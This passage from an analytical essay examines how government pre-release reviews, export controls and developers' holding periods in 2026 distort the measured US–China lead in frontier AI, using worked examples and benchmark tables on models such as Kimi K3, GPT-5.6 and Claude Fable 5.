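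$$\text{added delay} = \max(0,\; s + r - d)$$

Suppose Alder has a nearly finished model on day 0. It plans to do 20 days of its own safety tests alongside 25 days of product work, so without a required government review it would release the model on day 25. The table gives the delay that a review would add at each of three lengths, which American officials and companies argued over in 2026.

| Length of review | Review starts on day 0 | Review starts on day 20, after Alder's own tests |
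|---|---|---|
| 14 days | No delay | 9 days |
| 30 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| 90 days | 65 days | 85 days |

If the review starts on day 0, tripling it from 30 days to 90 makes the delay 13 times as long, because most of the 30-day review overlaps with Alder's own work. A later start also lengthens the delay. With a 30-day review, a government that will examine only the finished model delays release by 20 days more than one that accepts an early version.

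If Birch faces no such rule, each day the rule adds to Alder's lag shortens Alder's measured lead by a day. If the two holding periods were otherwise equal, a 25-day delay would make a true lead of six months look like 5.2 months. The true lead is still six months, provided Alder's staff can keep using the model during the review.

### Testing agreements and the June 2026 order

Government testing in the United States began with agreements between CAISI and individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the government had renegotiated the two older deals. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release. Participation is voluntary, so a company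 in a hurry could offer only a short evaluation, as Anthropic did when it gave the UK's AI Security Institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluation that short would add nothing to the release lag if it took place during testing the company was already doing.

President Trump was due to sign a more ambitious scheme on 21 May. He called off the ceremony because he disliked the text, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A source told Axios that David Sacks secured a compromise of 30 days and kept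 the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

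The order places the 30-day review before the developer's release to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model early, although news reports usually describe the review as coming before public release. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contemplates a narrow release to these partners after the review instead of an immediate public one. The public may therefore have to wait through both the review and the partner stage. If Alder's 30-day review started on day 0 and a 13-day partner stage followed it, the public would get the model on day 43, 18 days later than Alder had planned.

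However, the government may finish before the 30-day maximum. A company can also decline to take part, although Levi and colleagues warn that this might put it at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

The NSA director's discretion could also distort leads between American companies. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. If the NSA covered one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, only the first company's release would be late, and the rival would look closer than it was.

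### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers, rather than the order, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said other available models could already do the same things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

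Some approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June. The Commerce Department then withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

The shutdown did not lengthen Fable 5's release lag as usually measured, by release date, because Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, three days before the directive. The 19 days matter only when comparing what customers could use in June. The conditions for lifting the controls could have a more lasting effect. According to Baran (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls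 if Anthropic fell short. Coordinating with the government could happen during Anthropic's normal testing, or it could delay the next release.

GPT-5.6 is the better case for measuring a delay because the government stepped in before release. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. A limited preview for about 20 companies began on 26 June, according to Axios's *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). During the preview, CAISI did more testing and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The restriction ended with the general release on 9 July.

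Sam Altman wrote on the day of the preview that the company was offering it "instead of the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The request therefore seems to have added 13 days to the company's release lag, about a tenth of a four-month lead.

OpenAI's announcement makes this a little less certain, because the company also gave its uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, even though GPT-5.6 had not reached the "critical" cyber level in its safety framework. OpenAI might have phased the launch in some way without being asked. But Altman was describing the launch planned for that day, so his post is the better guide to what would have happened. The company did use the time, and Altman said afterwards that it had made "many changes" after talking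 to the administration, according to Axios.

Officials and critics disagree about whether OpenAI had a choice over when to release GPT 5.6. When Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model, a White House official replied that no permission was needed and that the timing of releases rested "entirely with the companies". The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls the arrangement effectively a licensing system, because OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The dispute makes little difference to measuring leads, because a request that a company feels unable to refuse delays a release as long as a legal order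 would.

### What the American framework asks for now

The White House presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Companies can volunteer such a model for review for up to 30 days before release. Officials encouraged them to submit versions as close to release as possible, which tends to add delay because the company has less of its own work left to do during the review.

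Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that in September companies still did not know how to start the process or who would review their models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The administration had not released the framework's text by 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* about it. The framework therefore formally requires nothing of anyone, and the delay it adds in practice depends on private talks between each company and the government.

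The framework's effect is hard to isolate, as in the case of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already slowed the release for its own safety work, and at least 27 days passed between the model's first known test results and the first customer's access. That is nearly long enough for a full government review, so if one took place during that time, it may have added almost no delay. OpenAI has not published the date officials first got the model.

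The framework exempts open-weight models, whichever country they come from, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering including them later. For now, the exemption could shorten the effective lag of the United States as a whole if an American open-weight developer came close to the frontier, because that developer could publish a capability while a closed rival's equally good model was still under review. But the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so in practice the exemption helps the followers more.

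### Europe, the American states and companies' own policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives a figure close to the American one. Its example of adequate time for most model evaluations is 20 business days, or four weeks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, so OpenAI could have met that standard without delaying the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the earliest known outside test began 12 days before release. If Anthropic's own evaluations had also begun then, the four-week standard would have delayed the release by about 16 days. The actual delay would probably have been shorter, because a company can begin its own evaluations well before outsiders see the model.

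A European rule affects measured leads only if the developer delays its release everywhere, because analysts generally date a model from its first public release in any country. If OpenAI launched a model in the United States in May and in France in July, its lead over Moonshot would still be measured from May.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has collected the best data on such regional delays. Its report *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these products later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes such as a shortage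 of computing capacity.

The best models were rarely delayed. British users never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held the top rank, but software developers there could use it through the API on the same day as Americans.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for just ten months of the period and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. In the first five months of 2026, no public release came late to the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation is, and the shutdown of Fable 5 in June fits that view.

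American states, including New York and California, have also begun to regulate the most capable models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act creates broadly similar duties. Neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing, and a company can write its report while it finishes the product, so the direct delay should be small.

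California's law may matter more because it gives companies' own policies some legal force. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the critical cyber level needs much stronger protections before release, and OpenAI says that Astra was its first model to reach that level. A company that has publicly promised such protections can no longer quietly drop them when a rival releases a model. The length of the delay still depends on how dangerous the model is and how soon the safeguards work. The leader usually has the most dangerous capabilities, so it will usually wait longest. Companies' own policies can therefore make measured leads too short even if every company has the same policy.

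### What Chinese developers face

The American framework depends on cooperation, and Chinese companies have no reason to join it. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the technology lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But Chinese developers have their own rules to follow.

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns content, including whether a chatbot gives politically forbidden answers. Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after the government approved it. Those five and a half months fell within the 14-month wait for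 a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. Baidu was presumably improving the model in the meantime, so approval cannot account for all the delay.

It is less clear that registration delays open-weight releases. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A company that puts a model into a Chinese chatbot is running such a service, but one that only uploads the weights for download may not be, so the two releases can have different lags. Most comparisons with American models use the release date of the weights or the API, so a delay to the Chinese app would not affect the measured lead.

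The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 could more directly affect the releases that analysts count. The draft list names 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. But a new model is not public until its developer uploads it, so the first release of its weights could well need a licence. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

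The draft does not restrict foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs, so Moonshot could launch a model through its API on the day it was ready and publish the weights only after getting a licence. The licensing delay would not change a lead that analysts measure from the API launch.

Chinese rules have therefore probably added little to the lags that matter for recent comparisons, although the October proposal could change that for open weights. If licensing delayed Chinese weights by 30 days and American reviews delayed closed models just as long, the delays would cancel out in the measured gap between their releases. If the American review ran alongside other work and added only five days, the measured American lead would be 25 days too long, assuming the lags were otherwise equal.

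### Whether testing costs the lead or only the appearance of one

Many critics think the American restrictions help China. The risk-intelligence firm RANE argued in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing and exporting models risk slowing American innovation and letting Chinese rivals win, both in developing models and in selling them abroad. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that exempting open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

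Release dates work well for the part of this argument about selling models abroad. A customer in Brazil who can't get the best American model in June may build a product on a Chinese one and keep using it. OpenAI objected that the government's process kept its best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, among others. That is a real loss for them even if OpenAI's research continues as before.

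The claim about development is weaker, because a review that delays only the release shortens the measured lead but not the true one. OpenAI's researchers could still use GPT-5.6 while the public waited for it. Such a delay might even help research a little by leaving more chips free for it.

Lost sales could still slow research later by leaving less money for chips. Developers now replace models so quickly that two weeks is a noticeable share of a model's time as its company's best. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's best generally available model for about 56 days before Astra replaced it. Without the government's request, it would have held that position for 69 days, so OpenAI lost almost a fifth of that period. The share of revenue lost must have been smaller, because customers kept paying for GPT-5.5 in the meantime, and nobody has shown that the loss delayed Astra.

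Testing would reduce a company's true lead if it kept the company's own staff away from the model. Axios reports that under the August framework, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, and the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a company's staff could lose some or all access to its best model while the government examines it.

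The time a developer loses to such a lockout depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose Alder's staff work 20% faster with the new model than with the old one. In a 30-day lockout, they do work that would have taken 25 days with the new model, so Alder falls five days behind where it would have been. If the new model doubles their speed, Alder loses 15 days. Either loss reduces Alder's lead at the next capability it reaches, and no correction for holding periods can restore that lead. A company could avoid much of the loss by keeping an earlier version in use, or by letting staff work with the model for several weeks before submitting it. The accounts of the framework do not make clear whether either is allowed, or whether the limits would stop all researchers from using a submitted model or only reduce the number who can.

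## How a change in holding periods can look like catching up

A constant difference between two developers' holding periods makes the measured lead wrong by the same amount every year. A changing difference is more misleading because the measured lead changes even when the true lead does not. If the leader starts keeping its models private for longer, its releases fall further behind its research, and a follower that has not sped up seems to gain on it.

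### Why a growing lag slows public progress

Suppose a developer's staff get a better capability $\Delta c$ months after an earlier one, and the holding period grows by $\Delta h$ months between the two. The releases are then $\Delta c + \Delta h$ months apart, so the public sees the same improvement spread over a longer time:

$$\frac{\text{public rate of progress}}{\text{internal rate of progress}} = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta h} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta h / \Delta c}$$

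The fraction $\Delta h / \Delta c$ is how much the lag grows per month of internal progress. If the lag is constant, the fraction is zero and public progress is as fast as internal progress, however long the lag is.

Suppose Alder makes nine months of internal progress, worth one point a month, while its holding period rises steadily from one month to four. Those nine months of progress take twelve months to come out, so Alder's public progress runs at 75% of its true rate. Birch stays six months behind Alder internally and always releases after one month.

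| Capability | Alder has it | Alder releases it | Birch has it | Birch releases it | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 7 | 6 months |
| 103 points | Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 9 | Month 10 | 5 months |
| 106 points | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 13 | 4 months |
| 109 points | Month 9 | Month 13 | Month 15 | Month 16 | 3 months |

The lead measured by release dates has shrunk by three months, but Birch's researchers are exactly as far behind as before. Extending this trend predicts a tie in month 25, which would require Alder's lag to keep growing until it reached seven months.

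A shrinking lag has the opposite effect. If Alder's holding period fell from four months to one over nine months of internal progress, Alder would release those nine months of progress in six, and its public progress would run at 150% of the true rate. Its measured lead would grow from three months to six, and it would seem to be pulling away from a rival that was keeping up.

The follower's lag matters too. If Birch cut its own holding period by three months, the measured lead would also shrink by three months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks something like this happened in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was viable and so looked closer to the leaders than it was. The R1 paper listed flaws that DeepSeek had not had time to fix, and the company fixed them in a version it released that May.

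### Telling a growing lag from real convergence

A growing lag affects score gaps and time gaps at different times. The next table shows the same example by calendar month. Alder's lag is one month until month 1, when the 100-point model comes out, and four months from month 13 on, when the 109-point model is out.

| Month | Alder's best public score | Birch's best public score | Score gap | Time gap |
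|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 7 | 104.5 | 100 | 4.5 points | 6 months |
| 13 | 109 | 106 | 3 points | 4 months |
| 16 | 112 | 109 | 3 points | 3 months |

The score gap starts to shrink as soon as Alder's releases slow down. The time gap, dated from when Alder first released a model at Birch's level, doesn't move until month 7, because until then Birch is still reaching levels that Alder released promptly. So a score gap that falls while the time gap holds steady is an early hint of a growing lag. (Epoch AI's version of the time gap reacts sooner, since a held successor leaves the old model at the top for longer.)

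The gaps also stop shrinking when the lag stops growing, whereas a follower that was really improving faster would keep gaining. The score gap stays at three points from month 13, and the time gap stays at three months from month 16.

If Alder goes back to a one-month lag in month 16 and releases its held models, its public score jumps from 112 to 115 and the score gap returns to six points that day. The time gap recovers more slowly. It stays at three months until Birch passes 112 points, and returns to six months only in month 22, when Birch releases a 115-point model.

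A new release by the leader is only weak evidence that it had been holding models back, though, because any better model widens the gap, even one finished the day before. It helps to check whose public trend line changed. A growing lag at the leader flattens the leader's line but doesn't change the follower's. If the follower's line has become steeper, the follower is either progressing faster or releasing its models sooner after finishing them.

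### Kimi K3 and the July debate

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked it third with 57 points, behind Fable 5 (60) and Sol (59) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56). The Decoder reports that K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking, which is based on people's preferences between answers, with a score of 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol.

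Axios declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI" was gone. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind.

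The size of the gap depended heavily on the index. On the Artificial Analysis scale, K3 falls between Opus 4.8 (released 28 May) and Fable 5 (released 9 June), so scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months. The preliminary ECI of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) gave a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

By 1 September, Epoch AI had a fuller score for K3 of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Other models' scores had also changed, but K3 was still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. American models first passed the lower end of the interval 7.1 months before K3 and the upper end 2.8 months before, so the data are too imprecise to support a confident claim of "five months".

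The official testers did not settle the argument. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a trend chart of American and Chinese models, but the chart covers only cyber ability, places K3 using a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and gives no lag in months. CAISI's last general estimate before K3, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that Chinese model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

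### Whether held-back models explain it

scaling01 thought that K3's apparent catch-up most likely came from OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their best models, because the legal position of frontier releases was uncertain. Chinese developers might have caught up with one generation of American models, on this view, while the American companies had already moved on to a much larger one. RANE (2026) likewise noted that the July rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos.

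ECI scores show how much Chinese models appeared to catch up. The table lists each Chinese model that set a new national record from December 2025 to July 2026. The time gap runs from the release of the first American model with a higher score to the release of the Chinese model. The score gap is the difference between the Chinese model's score and that of the best American model available on the day the Chinese model was released. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September.

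| Chinese record | Release | ECI | Time gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 months | 6.6 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 months | 6.9 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8 months | 9.2 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 months | 7.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
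| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 months | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

K3's time gap was barely shorter than GLM-5.1's in April. The time gap is a volatile measure and dropped from 7.8 months to 4.6 within one week that spring. The score gap changed more, from 8.2 points in May to 5.2. In the early part of a growing lag, the score gap would also fall while the time gap stayed fairly steady.

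But slower American gains account for only about half of the fall. Since September 2024 the American public frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, and Chinese records rose at the same pace from November 2025 to May 2026. At that rate, each side should have gained 2.2 points between 19 May and 16 July. The American frontier gained 0.8, about 1.5 points less than expected, while K3 raised the Chinese record by 3.8, about 1.5 points more. If the American release lag grew during those eight weeks, that could explain the American shortfall but not K3's above-trend gain.

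Holding can explain at most the American half of the narrowing, and may explain less. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line when OpenAI released it in April, so some slowing was to be expected afterwards. On 16 July the best American release was only 0.9 points below the line, which is well within the error of the scores.

The holding-back argument is much stronger on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first publicly available American model to beat K3's 57 points on that index. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, 142 days before K3's launch. If the February version would already have scored more than 57, Anthropic's lead on this index was 4.7 months minus however long Moonshot held K3 before launching it. The published gap would then be only 1.2 months mostly because Anthropic held its model for so long.

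That hold sharply slowed Anthropic's public progress. The known waits were 12 days for Claude Opus 4.6 and 105 days for Mythos Preview and the comparable Fable 5. One month of internal progress, from 24 January to 24 February, was therefore spread over four months of public releases, from 5 February to 9 June. The lag grew by three days for each day of internal progress, so by the formula, public progress between those two levels ran at 25% of the internal rate. The 12-day wait for Opus 4.6 is only a minimum. If Anthropic's staff had the model from 1 January, the rate was 44%, still a severe slowdown.

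On the ECI the same hold mattered less, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro made Mythos Preview's estimated level public on 23 April.

GPT-6 is a weaker example of a held model because OpenAI was still doing some of its training in July. A better American model almost certainly existed when K3 came out, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Opus 5 debuted first on the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points. But an eight-day wait before release is ordinary, and Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5 on the ECI.

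### Other explanations for K3's gains

The best evidence that K3 was a real improvement comes from tasks that Moonshot could not have seen. On Artificial Analysis's private test of long office projects, K3 came second with a rating of 1,547, behind Fable 5 at 1,583 and ahead of Sol at 1,495. Artificial Analysis reports that K3 gained 732 points over Kimi K2.6. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its money, whereas hardly anyone had used R1 for economically valuable work. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips, a skill that scaling01 considers useful for research.

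Moonshot claims that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that analysts also credited the companies' efficiency.

K3 is also much bigger than earlier models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), compared with one trillion in K2.6, 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion in GLM-5.2. thezvi attributes many of K3's gains to its size and expects it to be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump. The larger model costs more to run, and Moonshot raised the price of output from $4 to $15 per million tokens.

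If the follower's gains came from a larger model, the true lead did shrink, because abilities gained from size still count. But a one-time increase in size makes the follower's line step up only once, while better research methods could make it steeper for years. scaling01 doubts that size would break the trend at all, because neither of the two recent changes in the pace of AI progress was related to larger models.

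Some comparisons used benchmarks that favored K3. Moonshot published 35 results, in which K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. None of the 35 tested cyber ability or the handling of very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar emphasis, giving 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, while the ECI includes FrontierMath. These differences in what the benchmarks cover probably explain much of the difference between a gap of one or two months and a gap of about five.

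These explanations are compatible. Anthropic's hold made the gap on one index look shorter than it was, K3 was better and larger than any earlier Chinese model, and it did best on the kinds of tasks that the most quoted rankings measured.

### What happened after GPT-6 and the later Claude models

American releases restored the score gap within about seven weeks. On 1 September Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, four points above Fable 5 on the same version of the index. K3 had been three points behind Fable 5 in July, so it was now about seven behind the leader. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

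The gap on the ECI moved in the same direction. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra was about four points above Sol, which had been nearly four above K3 in Epoch AI's September data. The gap between Astra and K3 was therefore about eight points, up from five in July and equal to the average gap between open-weight and closed models from January to May.

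This looks like the release of held models in the example, but it would look much the same if OpenAI had built a better model over the summer. The known dates favour the second explanation for Astra, since only 49 days passed between K3's launch and Astra's first customers, and OpenAI was still training early in that period. Fable 5.1 could be a better example of a finished model waiting in July, but there is no AISI testing date to check.

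Comparing releases with the long-run trend is a better test of whether American holding periods had grown permanently. If they had grown by three months and research had continued at the same pace, public releases would have settled about 3.5 points below the old trend line. But the line stood at 165.3 on 3 September, and Astra's score corresponds to about 165 on the same version of the scale. So either any extra delay in early summer was temporary, or research inside the companies had sped up enough to hide a lasting delay, and we can't tell which from public scores.

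### Three per cent in October, nine months in November

The gap seemed to be closing again in October, when China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind the best American ones, the lowest figure on record. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, produced the estimate. Its analyst Robert Lea had put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported 6% for June.

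The 3% figure comes from two scores on one benchmark suite, LiveBench. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) ("DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash narrows the gap between top Chinese and American models to 3%") gives 81.1 points for the DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

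The percentage gap between two models' scores on a test with a maximum of 100 tends to shrink as both models improve. Suppose an American model scores 80 and a Chinese one 68, a gap of 15%. If both then double their odds of answering correctly, they score about 89 and 81, and the gap falls to 9% although neither has gained on the other in odds. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole fall to 3%. The two October scores are also close in odds, at about 5.0 to 1 and 4.3 to 1, so DeepSeek had got close to the leader on LiveBench's tasks.

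"The lowest on record" means the lowest in Bloomberg Intelligence's own series. China Daily's article also cites Stanford's AI Index, which used a different measure and put the American lead at 2.7% in March. By that measure, the gap had been smaller in the spring, when Lea was reporting a gap between 15% and 9%.

Changing the test can change such percentages even if the models stay the same. In July, K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 3% on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 57 points to Sol's 59. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which uses a later version of the index, gives scores of 44 and 47, a gap of 6%.

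LiveBench's numbers fit badly with the idea that the gap narrowed because American developers were holding back models. Fable 5.1 and Astra both came out around the start of September. On that explanation, their release should have widened the gap, at least if LiveBench had tested them by then. Instead, the gap fell from 6% in June to 3% after DeepSeek's release later in September.

On 27 November, seven weeks after the 3% report, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The headline gives export controls, the state of China's chip technology and a crackdown on distillation as the causes. Nine months is a worst case for a possible future time gap, while 3% is a score gap on one suite on one date, so both could be right. A nine-month gap would still be long by recent standards, since none of the Chinese records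 in the ECI table came more than 7.8 months after a better American model.

Forecasts like this one tend to give longer gaps than current measurements because the forward-looking gap has been longer than the backward-looking one. In July, scaling01's trend lines for individual companies projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level 8.6 months after Anthropic's April launch, and Z.ai 8.8 months after it. K3's backward-looking gap was then about five months. By contrast, the same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027. That date is particularly suspect because a trend line fitted while Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview would make Anthropic's public progress look too slow.

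The measurements closest to Ahmed's warning also disagree. The table sets them beside the earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Best American or closed model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Artificial Analysis index | Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 points; 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| 16 July | ECI (September data) | Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 points; 4.4 to 5.3 months |
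| Early September | ECI | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | About 8 points |
| 5 October | LiveBench | Anthropic's best, 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | 2.3 points, or 3% |
| December | Artificial Analysis index, new tests | Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 points, or 28% |
| 3 December | Raschka's estimate | Closed frontier | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The 18-point gap in December is six times July's on the same index, but part of the increase comes from the new tests. The ECI rows are the safest to compare with each other, and they show the score gap widening in September as new American models came out. Raschka's 93 days, about three months, is longer than K3's July gap on one index and shorter than its gap on the other. The time gap therefore did not clearly grow or shrink between July and December.

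## When followers learn from the leader's released models

The equation linking the measured lead to the true lead assumes that Birch's progress doesn't depend on Alder's releases. If Birch learns from those releases, the measured lead can stay the same for years while the true lead grows.

### Ways to learn from a rival's model

The most direct way for a follower to learn from the leader's model is distillation, or training on that model's answers. The follower can also have the leader's model grade attempts by the follower's model, then reward those that score well. scaling01 notes that using a stronger model as a judge can already count as distillation. The follower's engineers may also use the leader's model as an assistant, for example to write training software. None of this can begin until someone outside the leader can use the model.

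Copying a product idea takes less access, because a rival only has to see what the product does. Learning that something is possible takes only a believable announcement. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its rivals learned what such a model could do almost four months before they could query it. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading partly because followers can see from the frontier which direction to take.

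A follower that stole the leader's weights would not have to wait for a release. It could take them as soon as they existed, so its progress would track the leader's internal dates.

### The measured lead over a dependent follower

Suppose Alder first has a capability at month 0 and releases it after a holding period of $h_L$ months. Birch can't reach the capability without Alder's released model, and needs $d$ months from that release to match it. Birch therefore has the capability at month $h_L + d$, and releases it after its own holding period, $h_F$:

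$$\text{true lead} = h_L + d$$

$$\text{measured lead} = (h_L + d + h_F) - h_L = d + h_F$$

The measured lead does not depend on Alder's holding period. If $d$ is four months and Birch releases immediately, outsiders will measure a lead of four months whether Alder held its model for one month or for two years. The true lead is five months in the first case and 28 months in the second.

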